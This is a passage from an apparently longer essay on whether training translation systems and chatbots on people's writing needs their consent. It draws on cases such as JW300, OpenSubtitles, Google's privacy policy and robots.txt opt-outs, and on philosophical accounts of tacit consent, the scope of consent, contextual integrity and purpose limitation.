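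The sources' dates for the affair seem to conflict. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) and the case study *Masakhane: Use of the JW300 Dataset for Natural Language Processing* both date the legal advice to 2023. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) reports that OPUS, the website that distributed the corpus, removed it after a legal audit confirmed the breach. But *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (Palen-Michel, Kim and Lignos, 2022) had already reported that the corpus was unavailable.

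| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | The compilers publish JW300 | Agić and Vulić |
| February 2020 | Masakhane offers it for 101 African languages | *Masakhane* |
| March 2021 | Researchers still describe it as free for non-commercial use | *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* |
| 2022 | It is unavailable because the copyright holders had not given permission | Palen-Michel and colleagues |
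| 23–27 January 2023 | Researchers describe their copyright problems at a conference in South Africa | Hackett |

An audit in 2023 cannot have caused a withdrawal that had happened by 2022. Hackett gives no date for the advice. If Masakhane already had its refusal when the conference opened, as her account suggests, a 2023 date would leave three weeks of January for the advice, the request and the answer. More probably, they came earlier and the story became widely known in 2023.

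The sources also differ on who withdrew the corpus. Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, attribute the decision to the copyright holder, not OPUS. Both versions may be right, because OPUS's policy is to take files down when an owner complains. The sources disagree about the damage too. Hackett writes that Masakhane's models still exist but that it no longer uses the data, while according to the case study, the project could no longer share or deploy the models.

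The refusal did not keep the Witnesses' text out of other training sets. Hutchinson describes an audit that found significant amounts of Jehovah's Witnesses text, in 37 languages, in a preliminary version of MADLAD-400, a huge multilingual collection taken from 2022 snapshots of the web. Masakhane asked for permission and had to stop, while the web crawl gathered the same kind of material without asking, so in practice the rule penalizes people who ask.

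An organisation's permission is also not the same as consent from the individuals behind a text. *JWSign* (2023) presents a collection of links to sign-language Bible videos from Jehovah's Witnesses. Its compilers wrote to the organisation's lawyers in New York and Switzerland, had received no reply when the paper was written, and promised to respect a refusal. They did not contact the roughly 1,500 people who appear in the videos. They thought the privacy risk was negligible because they did not distribute the videos and trained systems only to turn signing into text.

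### Language communities that wanted terms

Speakers of a small language have an interest in such cases even when they wrote none of the text. Hutchinson points out that religious translations often exist to win converts, and that some have a colonial history. Of the 88 research papers in his sample that mentioned the Bible, nearly half concerned Indigenous languages. He suggests that researchers might seek consent from a religious community as a whole. When a language's main digital text is missionary literature, one could also ask researchers to seek consent from its speakers as a community, because the machine will reproduce their language in a preacher's vocabulary.

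Some holders of language data have set conditions or refused. Okorie and Marivate report that when researchers asked South Africa's public broadcaster for material, it replied that they would first need a licence, because a system trained on the material could make money. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media kept control of its Māori-language recordings instead of passing them to outside technology companies. The recordings are more useful for speech recognition than for translation, but the worry is the same, that a company will take a community's language and sell it back to them.

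This can happen even when everyone has volunteered. MakerereNLP, an African project, collected text and speech in East African languages, including voice recordings that people donated. Its licence for the data allows commercial use, as long as users credit the source and share any adapted data on the same terms. A company could therefore build a product from the recordings and charge the donors to use it. Okorie and Marivate quote an Igbo saying to the effect that it is easy to say "bring this, bring that" when the things come out of someone else's bag.

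Marivate is a co-founder of Masakhane, so this criticism comes from inside the movement that lost JW300. Researchers who needed another organisation's text were also responsible for text that their own communities had given. Marivate and Okorie still favour openness, but they want licences with different terms for a village, a university and a multinational, which standard licences don't have. Gloria Emezue of Lanafrica, quoted in *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*, prefers the term "data farming", arguing that people who set out to mine something are exploiting it.

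These communities mostly want translation and speech technology in their languages, and many are building it themselves. They object to who decides and who profits. A large payment to a government or a broadcaster might not satisfy them if the speakers had no say.

### The same complaints, from fewer people

Later protests against chatbots repeat much of this. Moorkens and colleagues mention artists and authors who found their pictures and books in training sets, and the *New York Times*, which sued OpenAI for allegedly using millions of its articles without permission. Lanier had said nearly the same about translators in 2017. Complaints about missing consent, missing pay and loss of control therefore predate chatbots. The translation disputes involve little distress about intimate conversations, which translation memories and religious magazines do not contain.

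At least one publisher of translations treats generative AI as a separate case. SuttaCentral, which publishes Buddhist texts, has given up all copyright in its English translations from the Pāli, so anyone may legally use them for any purpose. It nevertheless asks people not to use its content to create datasets "for generative AI or similar", a request quoted in *When Do Agents Help?* (2026). It is unclear whether an ordinary translation system counts as "similar". Still, since SuttaCentral lets people copy its translations for other purposes, it cannot be objecting to copying as such.

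The early objections stayed within small groups partly because few people could tell that they were affected. A translator saw her rates fall and knew that the agency had her files, but a blogger whose English helped a system choose "heavy rain" had no sign of it. Even translators rarely had proof, because developers had removed their names. Most were also freelancers who could not easily argue with the agencies that gave them work. A complaint about a corpus could end with its removal from a website, which satisfied the owner and gave nobody else a reason to investigate.

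Many of those who objected to how developers had gathered the data also used or built machine translation. Lanier found it useful, and Masakhane's members were devoted to it. But Lanier accepted translation training only if companies paid, and they did not. Anyone who agrees with him about translators has to reject premise 2 as it stands, and cannot use machine translation as a precedent for training chatbots on unpaid writing.

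## Why did wide alarm come only with chatbots, and does earlier silence count?

Translators, language communities and a few critics objected to translation training, whereas chatbot training drew lawsuits, open letters and headlines. Chatbots may wrong people in a way that translation systems do not, or most writers may never have heard about translation training. Two episodes help to distinguish these explanations, because in each one developers trained translation systems and later chatbots on the same kind of text.

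### Film subtitles

The OpenSubtitles collection began as a resource for translation research, and its 2016 edition held 2.6 billion sentences. Tiedemann (2016), one of its compilers, recommended the subtitles for machine translation, comparing languages and training systems that paraphrase. Researchers used them for years, and the people who wrote the films hardly protested.

In 2020 the research group EleutherAI released The Pile, a collection of text for training language models. It combined OpenSubtitles with 21 other sources, including Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts, European Parliament transcripts and the pirated books of Books3, according to Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025). EleutherAI took only the English subtitles, for their dialogue, and did not need the paired languages that had made OpenSubtitles valuable to translation researchers.

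Most film writers learned of this in November 2024 from *The Atlantic*. Reisner (2024), in *There’s No Longer Any Doubt That Hollywood Writing Is Powering AI*, found a collection of dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes, including every Best Picture nominee from 1950 to 2016 and at least 616 episodes of *The Simpsons*. Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Bloomberg had trained AI on it. Reisner had seen the collection mentioned in papers about language models and downloaded it, so none of this was secret. But one screenwriter, who had watched a chatbot closely imitate *The Godfather*, told Reisner that he had no way to prove what it had been trained on.

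The following month the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, wrote to Hollywood executives that technology companies had "looted the studios' intellectual property", and urged the studios to sue. The documentary director Alex Gibney told Nieman Lab that the use felt "invasive", and that it was "creepy" to think of his own narration feeding these models. Film Stories' *Dialogue from The Godfather, The Simpsons and thousands of other films* reported that the Writers' Guild of Great Britain wanted payment, and licences "at the discretion of writers".

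Tiedemann was content for developers to train language models on the subtitles, though he had not intended this, according to The A.V. Club's *AI is training itself on Hollywood's subtitles more than its scripts*. His approval cannot replace the writers' permission, because the compilers own none of the text, according to OPUS, the site that distributes the collection. The latest edition, OpenSubtitles2024, is now meant for language models as well as translation. Tiedemann and Luo, who presented it in 2026, doubled the size of the collection, which now has 7.7 million subtitle files aligned in over 3,000 language pairs.

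Screenwriters' objections to chatbots don't show that they accept translation, because by then they also knew more about how their work was being used. *The Atlantic* published a tool that let writers search for their own episodes, and nobody had built one when only translation researchers were interested in the subtitles. Some of the anger was also about copying itself, whatever its purpose. Film-makers already had a quarrel with subtitle sites, whose users often make the files by extracting text from discs and streams. Pixel Envy's *A Popular A.I. Training Set Includes Data from OpenSubtitles* doubts that this is legal, and the guild's letter mentioned the industry's decades of fighting piracy.

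### One sentence in Google's privacy policy

Google's case is closer to an experiment, because the company changed little more than a sentence. The main text of its December 2017 privacy policy did not mention training on public text. The May 2018 version had an explanatory note that Google might collect public information to "help train Google's language models and build features like Google Translate". The 15 December 2022 policy still had this wording, in a note and in a passage written for US state privacy laws.

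On 1 July 2023 Google changed "language models" to "AI models" and lengthened the list of examples to "products and features like Google Translate, Bard, and Cloud AI capabilities". Bard was Google's chatbot, later renamed Gemini. Silicon Republic, a technology news site, compared the two wordings and wrote that the update gave Google more power than before. But Bard ran on a language model, so the December wording, read literally, already covered it.

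Google itself made a point close to the consistency argument. Slator's *Google Updates Privacy Policy to Give Bard the Google Translate Treatment* quotes a spokesperson, Christa Muldoon, who said that the policy had "long been transparent" about training on the open web for services like Translate, and that the update "simply clarifies that newer services like Bard are also included".

Critics were not persuaded. Within two weeks, a class action in California accused Google of taking text that people had shared "for specific purposes, not one of which was to train large language models". *Google has been ‘secretly stealing everything ever created on the internet’* (Cuthbertson, 2023) reports that the plaintiffs cited the new wording as a sign that Google thought it was free to use everything online. Google called the claims baseless. Werd I/O's *Google Says It'll Scrape Everything You Post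 Online for AI* argued that people who publish online expect others to read their words, but not to model and analyse them.

Some of the alarm rested on a misreading. Schneier on Security's *Google Is Using Its Vast Data Stores to Train AI* (2023) presented the change as involving "all the surveillance data" Google had captured. One reader replied that "publicly available information" did not sound like Google's own stores, while another wondered about Gmail and Google Drive, which Google's wording did not cover.

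Still, this episode is better evidence of a real difference in attitude than the subtitles are. Anyone who read the new sentence learned about Translate and Bard together, so ignorance about Translate cannot explain why the protest centred on Bard. The news coverage might explain it, since reporters presented Bard as the new element. Not everyone distinguished between the two. London Freelance Branch's *Google ’fessed up to mass copyright breach*, written for freelance journalists, said they had "long assumed" Google was pouring all the text it could find into both Translate and Bard, and called the whole practice a breach of copyright.

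### Protests that did not begin with a chatbot

People objected to machine learning on their data before ChatGPT existed. In 2019 reporters revealed that Amazon, Google and Apple had people listening to recordings from their voice assistants. The listeners transcribed short clips and checked whether the software had understood them, to improve speech recognition. Some clips came from devices that had switched on by accident. An anonymous whistleblower at one of Apple's contractors told the *Guardian* that the listeners heard medical details and couples having sex. Apple suspended the programme, apologised, and from then on asked users to opt in. By December 2022 Google stated in its privacy policy that outside contractors listened to samples of users' saved audio.

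The same scandal also involved machine translation. In August 2019 the news site Motherboard reported that Microsoft's contractors were listening to personal conversations held through Skype's translation feature. The report caused the same kind of anger as the recordings from Alexa and Siri. People seem to have cared more that the speech was private than about what the company used it for.

Slack, a workplace messaging service, drew criticism in May 2024 when users noticed that its privacy principles allowed it to analyse customers' messages and files to develop machine-learning models unless the customer opted out by email. Slack said that it used these models to recommend channels and emoji and to rank search results, and that it did not train language models on customers' messages. It then rewrote the principles. Only the organisation that ran a workspace could opt out, so employees who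 disliked the practice had to persuade their employer to do so.

In November 2024 Daniel van Strien, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, published a dataset of one million public posts from Bluesky, a social network. He offered it for machine-learning research and experiments with social media data, and no product was involved. Bluesky's users protested at once, and van Strien took the dataset down within about a day, apologising for ignoring transparency and consent. Other people then posted much larger collections, partly to mock the protest.

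Meta's autumn 2026 terms would have required businesses with accounts to let it use content from their own websites, rather than their Facebook or Instagram posts, to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products. Cole (2026) describes Meta's retreat in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*. After journalists and other users objected, Meta postponed the terms from 30 October to 20 November, deleted the word "train", and limited the uses to advertising and business products. A Norwegian court temporarily suspended the terms in a case that 180 media companies supported, and the UK's competition authority said it would investigate. In early November Meta paused the terms altogether.

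### Five explanations

Each of the usual explanations for the alarm over chatbots covers some of these cases and misses others.

| Explanation | Cases it explains | Cases it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| People had not known about the practice | OpenSubtitles, voice assistants, Slack, Bluesky | Meta, which announced its terms in advance; the freelance writers who had long assumed that Google used their text |
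| The systems had become able to write and converse | OpenSubtitles, Google's policy, perhaps Meta | Voice assistants; Slack's emoji and channel suggestions |
| The systems threatened people's work | OpenSubtitles, Meta's terms for news sites | Voice assistants, Slack, most Bluesky users |
| The data were private | Voice assistants (and Skype's translator), Slack | OpenSubtitles, Bluesky, Meta, Google's policy as written |
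| People distrusted large companies | Google, Meta, voice assistants, Slack | Bluesky; the lack of protest when Google named only Translate |

Ignorance explains much of the timing. People usually protested within days of finding out, in both 2019 and 2024. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, where they used a language model to sort 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. About 74,000 concerned privacy, including a group about training without consent whose writers often described their dismay at discovering the practice. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the public, so the posts show that some people feel this way but not how many. Ignorance also doesn't explain why the discovery upsets people, since they often learn of company practices they hadn't known about and take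 little interest in most of them.

The alarm over voice assistants in 2019 is strong evidence against the view that only generative AI alarms people. Few users had then seen a machine write a convincing paragraph, and the software only had to recognise speech. Slack is a weaker counterexample, because by May 2024 many users would have read "machine-learning models" and thought of a chatbot, so some may have been angry about something Slack was not doing.

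Distrust of large companies does not easily explain why chatbots caused wide alarm when machine translation had not. Google was already very large when it said that it used public text for Translate, and few people complained. Distrust could explain the difference only if it had grown sharply by 2023, or if people trust a company with one use of their words but not with another. In the second case, critics of chatbots would still need to justify treating the two uses differently.

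The cases make more sense as two kinds of alarm than as one. When a company uses private speech or messages, people object even if the system only suggests emoji or translates calls. When the text is public, they have objected mostly to systems that generate text, or to data that might be used to train them. The Bluesky case fits this loosely, since van Strien's dataset was for research in general but appeared when users were already worried about AI companies. All six cases are famous because people protested, and nobody keeps a list of the datasets that caused no trouble. The cases can therefore rule out an overly broad explanation, but they cannot show how common each reaction is.

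### Websites that turn crawlers away

A site's owner can also refuse without a public statement, by adding lines to the site's robots.txt file. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited 14,000 web domains whose text was in three open training collections. They used archived robots.txt files going back to 2016 to track how much of the text came from domains that barred at least one major AI or archiving crawler from the whole site.

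The share rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sources, which professionals usually maintain, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites had the largest increase, from 3% to nearly 45%.

The owners distinguished between uses, even when the crawlers belonged to the same company. In C4, one of the three collections, the largest sites closed off 9.8% of the text to Google's AI crawler and only 1.0% to its search crawler. Distrust of Google can hardly explain that difference. But search engines send readers to sites and AI crawlers mostly don't, so the gap may reflect the owners' wish to keep those readers as much as their views about what is wrong.

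The timing is also ambiguous, because the restrictions rose right after OpenAI and Google gave site owners separate names for blocking their AI crawlers, in the second half of 2023. Some owners may have become unwilling that year, while others may have long been unwilling and only then had an easy way to show it. And since robots.txt lists crawlers rather than purposes, we can't tell from the figures how many owners would have refused translation research. A site that blocks Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, keeps its text from both the translation researchers and the chatbot developers who use the archive.

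More recent counts are higher for prominent sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and a 2026 finding that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler. Opt-outs are rarer among ordinary sites. In October 2026, Lawenda's own crawl of 3.4 million sites in five countries found opt-outs from AI training on 0.70% of sites in Germany and 3.82% in the Czech Republic, with Poland, Slovakia and Hungary in between.

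Platforms, rather than site owners, set many of those opt-outs. Lawenda compared each file with the templates of hosting companies and shop platforms, and attributed 15% to 78% of opt-outs, depending on the country, to settings that a platform had switched on for its customers. The share was highest in the Czech Republic, where a shop platform called Shoptet had made "no AI training" its default. In a sample of 25 shops, the line appeared in 23 shops' files within the same few weeks of August and September 2026. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

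If Marta opened a honey shop on Shoptet, the platform would opt her site out of AI training by default, and she might never know. She could change the setting, but few people change settings. Where a platform switched the opt-out on, 60% to 95% of its sites had it, and where owners had to switch it on themselves, at most 2.1% did. Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent".

These figures probably understate refusal somewhat, because Lawenda drew the lists of sites from Common Crawl, which seldom records a site that blocks it. A random sample from the Slovak registry suggested that this method missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs. A bigger problem is that a site's settings may not reflect any decision by its owner. Critics of AI training therefore overreach if they count Shoptet's default as thousands of individual refusals, as do developers who count an empty robots.txt file as permission.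 The owner often isn't the author either, and a forum's users and a newspaper's freelancers can't change the file. Longpre and colleagues sensibly don't claim that sites without restrictions had consented.

### When silence is consent

Silence is sometimes consent. A. John Simmons set out the conditions in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), while testing John Locke's idea that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. Simmons imagines a chairman who tells the board that its next meeting will be on a different day and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed to come. Their silence counts as consent because they know that he is asking and that silence will be taken as an answer, they have a clear way and enough time to object, and nothing terrible happens to anyone who does.

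Simmons thought most citizens don't meet these conditions with respect to their governments. Web authors around 2010 also fell far short of them.

Google announced in 2006 that it was counting word sequences from the public web and using them for translation, but it did so on a blog for researchers. Its main privacy policy still did not mention the practice in December 2017. A blogger in 2010 could hardly have known that she was helping to build a translator. Even if she had known, nobody had asked her permission, so she had no reason to think that anyone would take her silence as consent.

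The robots.txt file dates from the 1990s, so a blogger with her own site could turn crawlers away. But she could not use it to let Google index her posts for search while keeping them out of translation. If her blog was hosted, she might not have controlled the file at all. OPUS's takedown policy does let a writer refuse, but only if she knows that her sentences are in the corpus.

The blogger could have kept her writing away from Google's translators only by keeping it off Google altogether, and so away from most of her possible readers. A hobbyist might accept that, but someone who lived by her writing could not. Film-makers still face a similar choice. Rachel Antell of the Archival Producers Alliance told Nieman Lab that the only sure protection from scraping was to keep a film and its scripts offline, and she thought it wrong to push people to such extremes.

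A few authors may have met all three conditions. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada held that a writer had given Google an implied licence when he knew that it kept copies of web pages, knew which line of code would prevent this, and deliberately left the line out. That argument depended mainly on his knowledge, so it does not extend to people who lacked it.

A developer could reply that web convention let crawlers take whatever robots.txt did not forbid, and that people who publish on the web accept its conventions. This has some merit, but the convention developed around search engines, which copied pages in order to send readers to them. People who accepted that arrangement were probably not also agreeing to later ones. Researchers who study public posts don't usually claim that posting publicly implies consent. Rowe and colleagues state that the public availability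 of Reddit posts "does not equate to implicit user consent", so they paraphrased the posts they cited.

Silence might still be evidence that people did not mind, even if it wasn't consent. How good the evidence is depends on how many people knew. Take a million bloggers in 2010, and suppose that one in a thousand knew about translation training and that one in fifty of those who minded would complain in public. If half of all bloggers would have minded, the number of complaints is

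1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 10

If only 5% would have minded, there is one complaint. An observer would see almost no complaints either way and could not tell widespread resentment from near-universal indifference. If half the bloggers found out, there would be 5,000 complaints if resentment was widespread and 500 if it was rare, an obvious difference. The numbers are invented, but any low level of awareness would hide the difference in the same way. So the quiet of the 2000s gives very little support to premise 2, the claim that translation training was permissible.

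### Objecting late

Some people distrust the protests against chatbots because they came so late. Developers had been training on web text for well over a decade and had spent a great deal of money believing that nobody minded.

The complaint about earlier silence is fair against someone who knew, could easily have spoken up, and let others build on her silence, but not against someone who has only just found out. Nancy Kates, whose 2013 documentary about Susan Sontag is in the subtitle collection, told Nieman Lab that she had not realised the practice reached "tiny producing entities like me". She could not have objected when The Pile appeared in 2020, let alone when the translation researchers were at work. The developers knew all along whose text they had and that they had not asked to use it, so if they relied on the writers' silence, they relied on an ignorance they could have ended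 by telling the writers.

Some people also suspect that writers began to object on principle only when chatbots threatened their income. This is probably true of some writers. But a person can have a claim for years without pressing it. An orchard owner who lets the village children take fallen apples may still object when a cider company arrives with a lorry, and we would not tell her that she should have objected sooner. We might ask her what the difference is, and she could point to how much the company is taking and that it plans to sell what it makes.

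Objecting late does limit what a writer can reasonably demand. She can still ask a developer to leave her work out of the next model, and that request is as strong today as it would have been in 2010. She would find it harder to justify insisting that the developer destroy a finished model that millions of people use, particularly if she was one of the few who knew about the training and said nothing. A demand for payment for past use falls between these two, because it doesn't require the developer to undo anything or depend on when she found out.

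Writers who didn't know that translation systems were trained on people's writing can be excused for not objecting, but only until they find out. Since July 2023, Google's privacy policy has named Translate and its chatbot in the same sentence. Someone who has read that sentence and still uses Translate without complaint while protesting against Gemini can no longer claim ignorance, and has to explain what the difference is.

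## Does agreeing to one use of a text cover another?

Suppose Marta reads the sentence in Google's privacy policy and doesn't mind helping Translate, but objects to helping Gemini. Her position makes sense only if permission to use a text for one purpose can exclude others. Some people think developers need no permission to learn from public text, in which case Marta has no permission to withhold. Others think every use needs its own permission, so in their view Google also wronged her when it built Translate. A third group thinks whether consent is needed depends on the use.

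### What a "yes" covers

Consent has limits. In *The Scope of Consent*, a handbook chapter, the philosopher Neil Manson points out that a patient who agrees to surgery on her ear has not agreed to surgery on her foot. But she can consent to an act without knowing everything about it. If she lets a doctor take blood, her consent covers using a syringe from Scotland, even though she never specifically agreed to that. Marta and Google disagree about whether the difference between a translator and a chatbot affects consent, as the difference between an ear and a foot does, or is irrelevant to it, like the syringe's origin.

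Manson thinks the answer doesn't depend only on whether a writer would have said yes if she had known about the other use, because people often regret a decision once they learn more, and their regret doesn't cancel the consent they gave.

Tom Dougherty compares three other answers in a book also called *The Scope of Consent*. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* illustrates them with an example in which you invite a friend to stay at your summer house while you are away, and the friend brings a dog. On one account, your consent covers the dog only if you intended it to. On another, you must also have communicated that intention. Dougherty prefers a third, on which your consent covers the dog if the evidence supports interpreting your invitation that way. This includes evidence the friend should have gathered, for instance by asking you.

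A blogger in 2010 had no intentions about translation training and communicated none, so on the first two accounts she did not permit the training of either translation systems or chatbots. On Dougherty's account, a developer could cite the web's robots.txt convention as evidence of permission, but a developer who was unsure could have asked her. The account might separate the two uses if a blogger had read Google's 2018 note about Translate and knowingly left her blog open to Google's crawler, since that would be at least some evidence that she accepted translation. Woodard doubts that the account gives much guidance in messy cases, because the two sides will disagree about which evidence counts, as developers and writers do.

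### Learning without asking

Kaufman defends training by comparing it to the way people learn from one another's work without asking. He thinks that what is fine for us to do with our brains "should be equally ok for us to do with our tools". But he accepts that nobody may draw too heavily on a single source without permission or acknowledgement, and since the programs don't detect when they cross that limit, their users have to judge. He mentions that Copilot, a coding assistant, completed a well-known piece of code word for word, and he faults the copying rather than the learning.

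If he is right, the argument covers both machine translators and chatbots. It assumes that people may learn from published work without asking, and that machine learning is similar enough for the same rule to apply. Hardly anyone would deny the first assumption, but the reasons for it may not apply to machines. People can't help learning from what they read, and a rule against it would restrict their thoughts. A company chooses which files to collect and could leave Marta's out. Human learners also tend to take part in the same exchange of knowledge, so the beekeeper who learns about mites from Marta may answer someone else's question next year.

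Kaufman's principle that tools may do whatever brains may do is also hard to defend outside language. People recognise faces all day without permission. Clearview AI, as Pistilli and Trevelin recount, gathered billions of photographs from social media and other sites and built a facial recognition tool that police forces came to use widely. By Kaufman's principle, Clearview did nothing wrong by learning those faces. Kaufman could reply that Clearview's tool identifies the people in the photographs, whereas language training rarely reveals anything about Marta. This is a good reply, but it shifts the argument from how a machine learns to what people can do with it afterwards, and translators and chatbots differ in that respect.

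Kaufman does not discuss speed or scale. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 40,000 years to read the 2 trillion tokens that Google's translation researchers were using by 2007. Still, if each act of reading is harmless, it isn't obvious why a great many would be worse.

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), the privacy theorist Nissenbaum gives one explanation, using a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest remarks at a party that the first person who confessed to him admitted to a murder. Later, another guest greets the priest and mentions that he was the first person to confess to him. Together, the two remarks reveal that the guest confessed to murder, though neither does so alone. Nissenbaum also rejects the idea that anyone may use information once it is visible to others. Other shoppers can see what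 is in your trolley, but that doesn't entitle a data broker to record what is in everybody's.

These examples concern privacy, so they only partly fit training. A million posts about bees mostly provide knowledge of bees, not of Marta. Scale lets the developer make a product that no single reader could, which may be a reason to ask the writers' permission or pay them. But the same was true of Google's translation models in 2007, so critics who use scale against Kaufman's comparison can't also use it to excuse translation.

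### Asking for every use

The strictest view leaves authors in charge of everything that happens to their words. It rests on three claims:

1. A writer who publishes a text keeps the right to decide what people do with it, apart from reading it.
2. Permission for one kind of use does not extend to another.
3. Failing to object is not permission.

Angelina McMillan-Major, a computational linguist who works on endangered languages, comes close to this view in an interview with Sengul-Jones, *What Does Consent Mean in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)?* She wants consent to be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific, a standard she takes from writing about consent and the body. She doesn't count an opt-out default as consent, because people may not know they can refuse. She expects researchers who want to use an old recording of an endangered language to go to the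 speaker's family, explain what they will share and what may result, and give something back.

Developers can't visit a billion families to ask for consent, but Sherman (2025), in *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee*, an essay for the privacy group EPIC, does not accept this as an excuse. He argues that when companies call mass scraping "necessary", they mean only that the product they have chosen to build requires it. By the same reasoning, photographing every American would be "necessary" for a national facial recognition system. Still, Sherman wants developers to weigh privacy honestly against the benefits, not to get consent every time. He also distinguishes AI that helps detect cancer from a chatbot that writes advertisements.

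Anyone who accepts all three claims has to condemn many things besides chatbots. Search engines copy and index pages that authors published for people to read. Google used the same kind of word counts for spelling correction as for translation. A linguist who counts how often bloggers write "heavy rain" would first need permission from every blogger.

The first claim is the most doubtful. Nobody can waive a duty that doesn't exist, so we need a reason to think that counting Marta's words breaches a duty to her. A defender could narrow the claim to uses that reproduce an author's words or imitate her. The narrower claim would exempt the spelling checker, but also most translation training and much chatbot training, since a model is unlikely to repeat an ordinary blog post.

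Requiring consent to be reversible raises a different problem, because one person's data is very hard to remove from a trained model. If valid consent depended on being able to remove it, even an enthusiastic volunteer could not validly agree to help train a neural translator. A more workable requirement would let people withdraw from future training, much as someone who withdraws consent to being touched can stop the touching but cannot undo it.

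Politeness can also require us to ask people for things they have no right to withhold. Manson's example is the empty seat next to a stranger on a train. It is polite to ask before sitting down, though the stranger probably has no right to keep the seat free and would be rude to refuse for no reason. Perhaps developers owed web authors a similar courtesy, in which case not asking would have been inconsiderate but nothing like theft. This could explain why a writer who would have said yes is still annoyed that nobody asked.

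### One forum post and two systems

Nissenbaum's theory, called contextual integrity, offers a way to make the need for consent depend on circumstances. She defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, so a fact doesn't have to stay secret for its owner to keep her privacy. What matters is whether it moves according to the norms of the setting. To describe a flow, one has to specify five things:

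- **Subject:** the person the information is about.
- **Sender:** whoever passes it on.
- **Recipient:** whoever gets it.
- **Information type:** a symptom, a salary, a grade and so on.
- **Transmission principle:** the condition on which it passes, such as in confidence, for money or because the law requires it.

The subject's consent is only one possible transmission principle, or rule for how information may be passed on. The law requires taxpayers to report their earnings, and Nissenbaum sees no loss of privacy in that. A priest who repeats a confession to an outsider, however, breaches a norm.

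Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, set out a procedure for judging a flow of information. The first step is to compare the flow with the norms of its setting. If it conforms to them, the analysis ends. If it breaches them, or if no norm covers it (which they call a "lacuna"), the next step is to evaluate the practice in three stages, by looking at who gains and loses, at its effects on values such as fairness and liberty, and at whether it serves the purposes of the setting.

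Suppose Marta mentioned in her Reddit answer about mites that she had neglected her hives during the divorce. Suppose also that Google, under its licence from Reddit, trains both a translator and a chatbot on that answer.

| | A beekeeper reads the answer | Google trains a translator on it | Google trains a chatbot on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Marta | Marta | Marta |
| **Sender** | Marta, through Reddit | Reddit | Reddit |
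| **Recipient** | Anyone who opens the page | Google | Google |
| **Information type** | Advice on mites and a remark about her divorce | The same | The same |
| **Transmission principle** | Marta posts it openly, for discussion | Reddit supplies it in bulk for money, without asking her | The same |

The two kinds of training match on all five parameters, and both differ from ordinary reading. If one breaches the norms of the forum, so does the other. They differ only in how Google uses the post, and use is not one of the parameters. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta urged her to add it because American rules on health and financial privacy often refer to use, and she writes that she is "increasingly persuaded". One of her reasons is that a company can get around limits on the flow of data by buying the company that holds it. Translators face the same problem when another company buys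 their agency.

The two uses of Marta's post differ in what the systems produce. The translator translates other people's text, so her remark about her divorce almost certainly reaches nobody. A chatbot may pass her advice, without her name, to a stranger, and it could also repeat the remark, though this is unlikely. This is a second flow of information, with new recipients, and it needs its own assessment.

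However, the purposes of the forum don't clearly favour the translator. Beekeepers post there to help one another. A chatbot that passes on good advice about mites also helps beekeepers, at least until so many people ask the chatbot that nobody answers questions on the forum any more. A translator helps more modestly, by letting a Polish beekeeper read the thread. Which of them serves the forum better depends on how people behave, which we can't predict from the theory.

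The theory doesn't supply the norm either. In 2010 there was probably no norm about training on forum posts, so the theory would have had none to apply to translation training. Nissenbaum gives settled norms the benefit of the doubt because they usually reflect a compromise between different interests. Most writers had never heard of training on public text by 2022, so they can't have reached a compromise about it, though a defender of translation might say the practice had become settled by then. Nissenbaum also concedes that some practices may be settled only because they suit the powerful.

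*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) draws a simpler test from Nissenbaum's theory, under which developers training a model for public use should use only text whose writers meant it for the public. Both systems could then use Marta's forum answer, but not her chat about the divorce. The test is easier to apply, but it depends mainly on the intended audience, which brings it close to the assumption about shopping trolleys that Nissenbaum rejects.

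Researchers often simplify contextual integrity in this way. *Position* (2025), a paper on applying the theory to language models, criticizes others for borrowing Nissenbaum's roles but omitting the values and goals that norms support, and for assuming that privacy law already states the norms. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls the theory "a distant ideal", partly because social norms are so hard to define. Surveys could show what a forum's users expect, but not that the expectation is justified.

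The theory also covers only personal information. Without the remark about the divorce, Marta's post is only advice about mites. Any claim she has over it would then be an author's claim, which Nissenbaum did not mean her five parameters to settle.

### Keeping to the purpose

Purpose limitation deals with use directly. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) divides it into two duties. Whoever collects personal data must state its purpose at the start, then use it only in ways compatible with that purpose. The principle is part of European law, but people in any country can hold it as a moral view. A 1973 American list of fair information principles already required that people be able to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for others without their consent.

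Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, quote that list and use an imaginary case to explain why the principle matters morally. Psychiatric patients give voice recordings to a hospital so that researchers can learn to detect depression. The researchers remove the names and train a working model. An insurance company then obtains the model and uses it to assess people who call its hotline.

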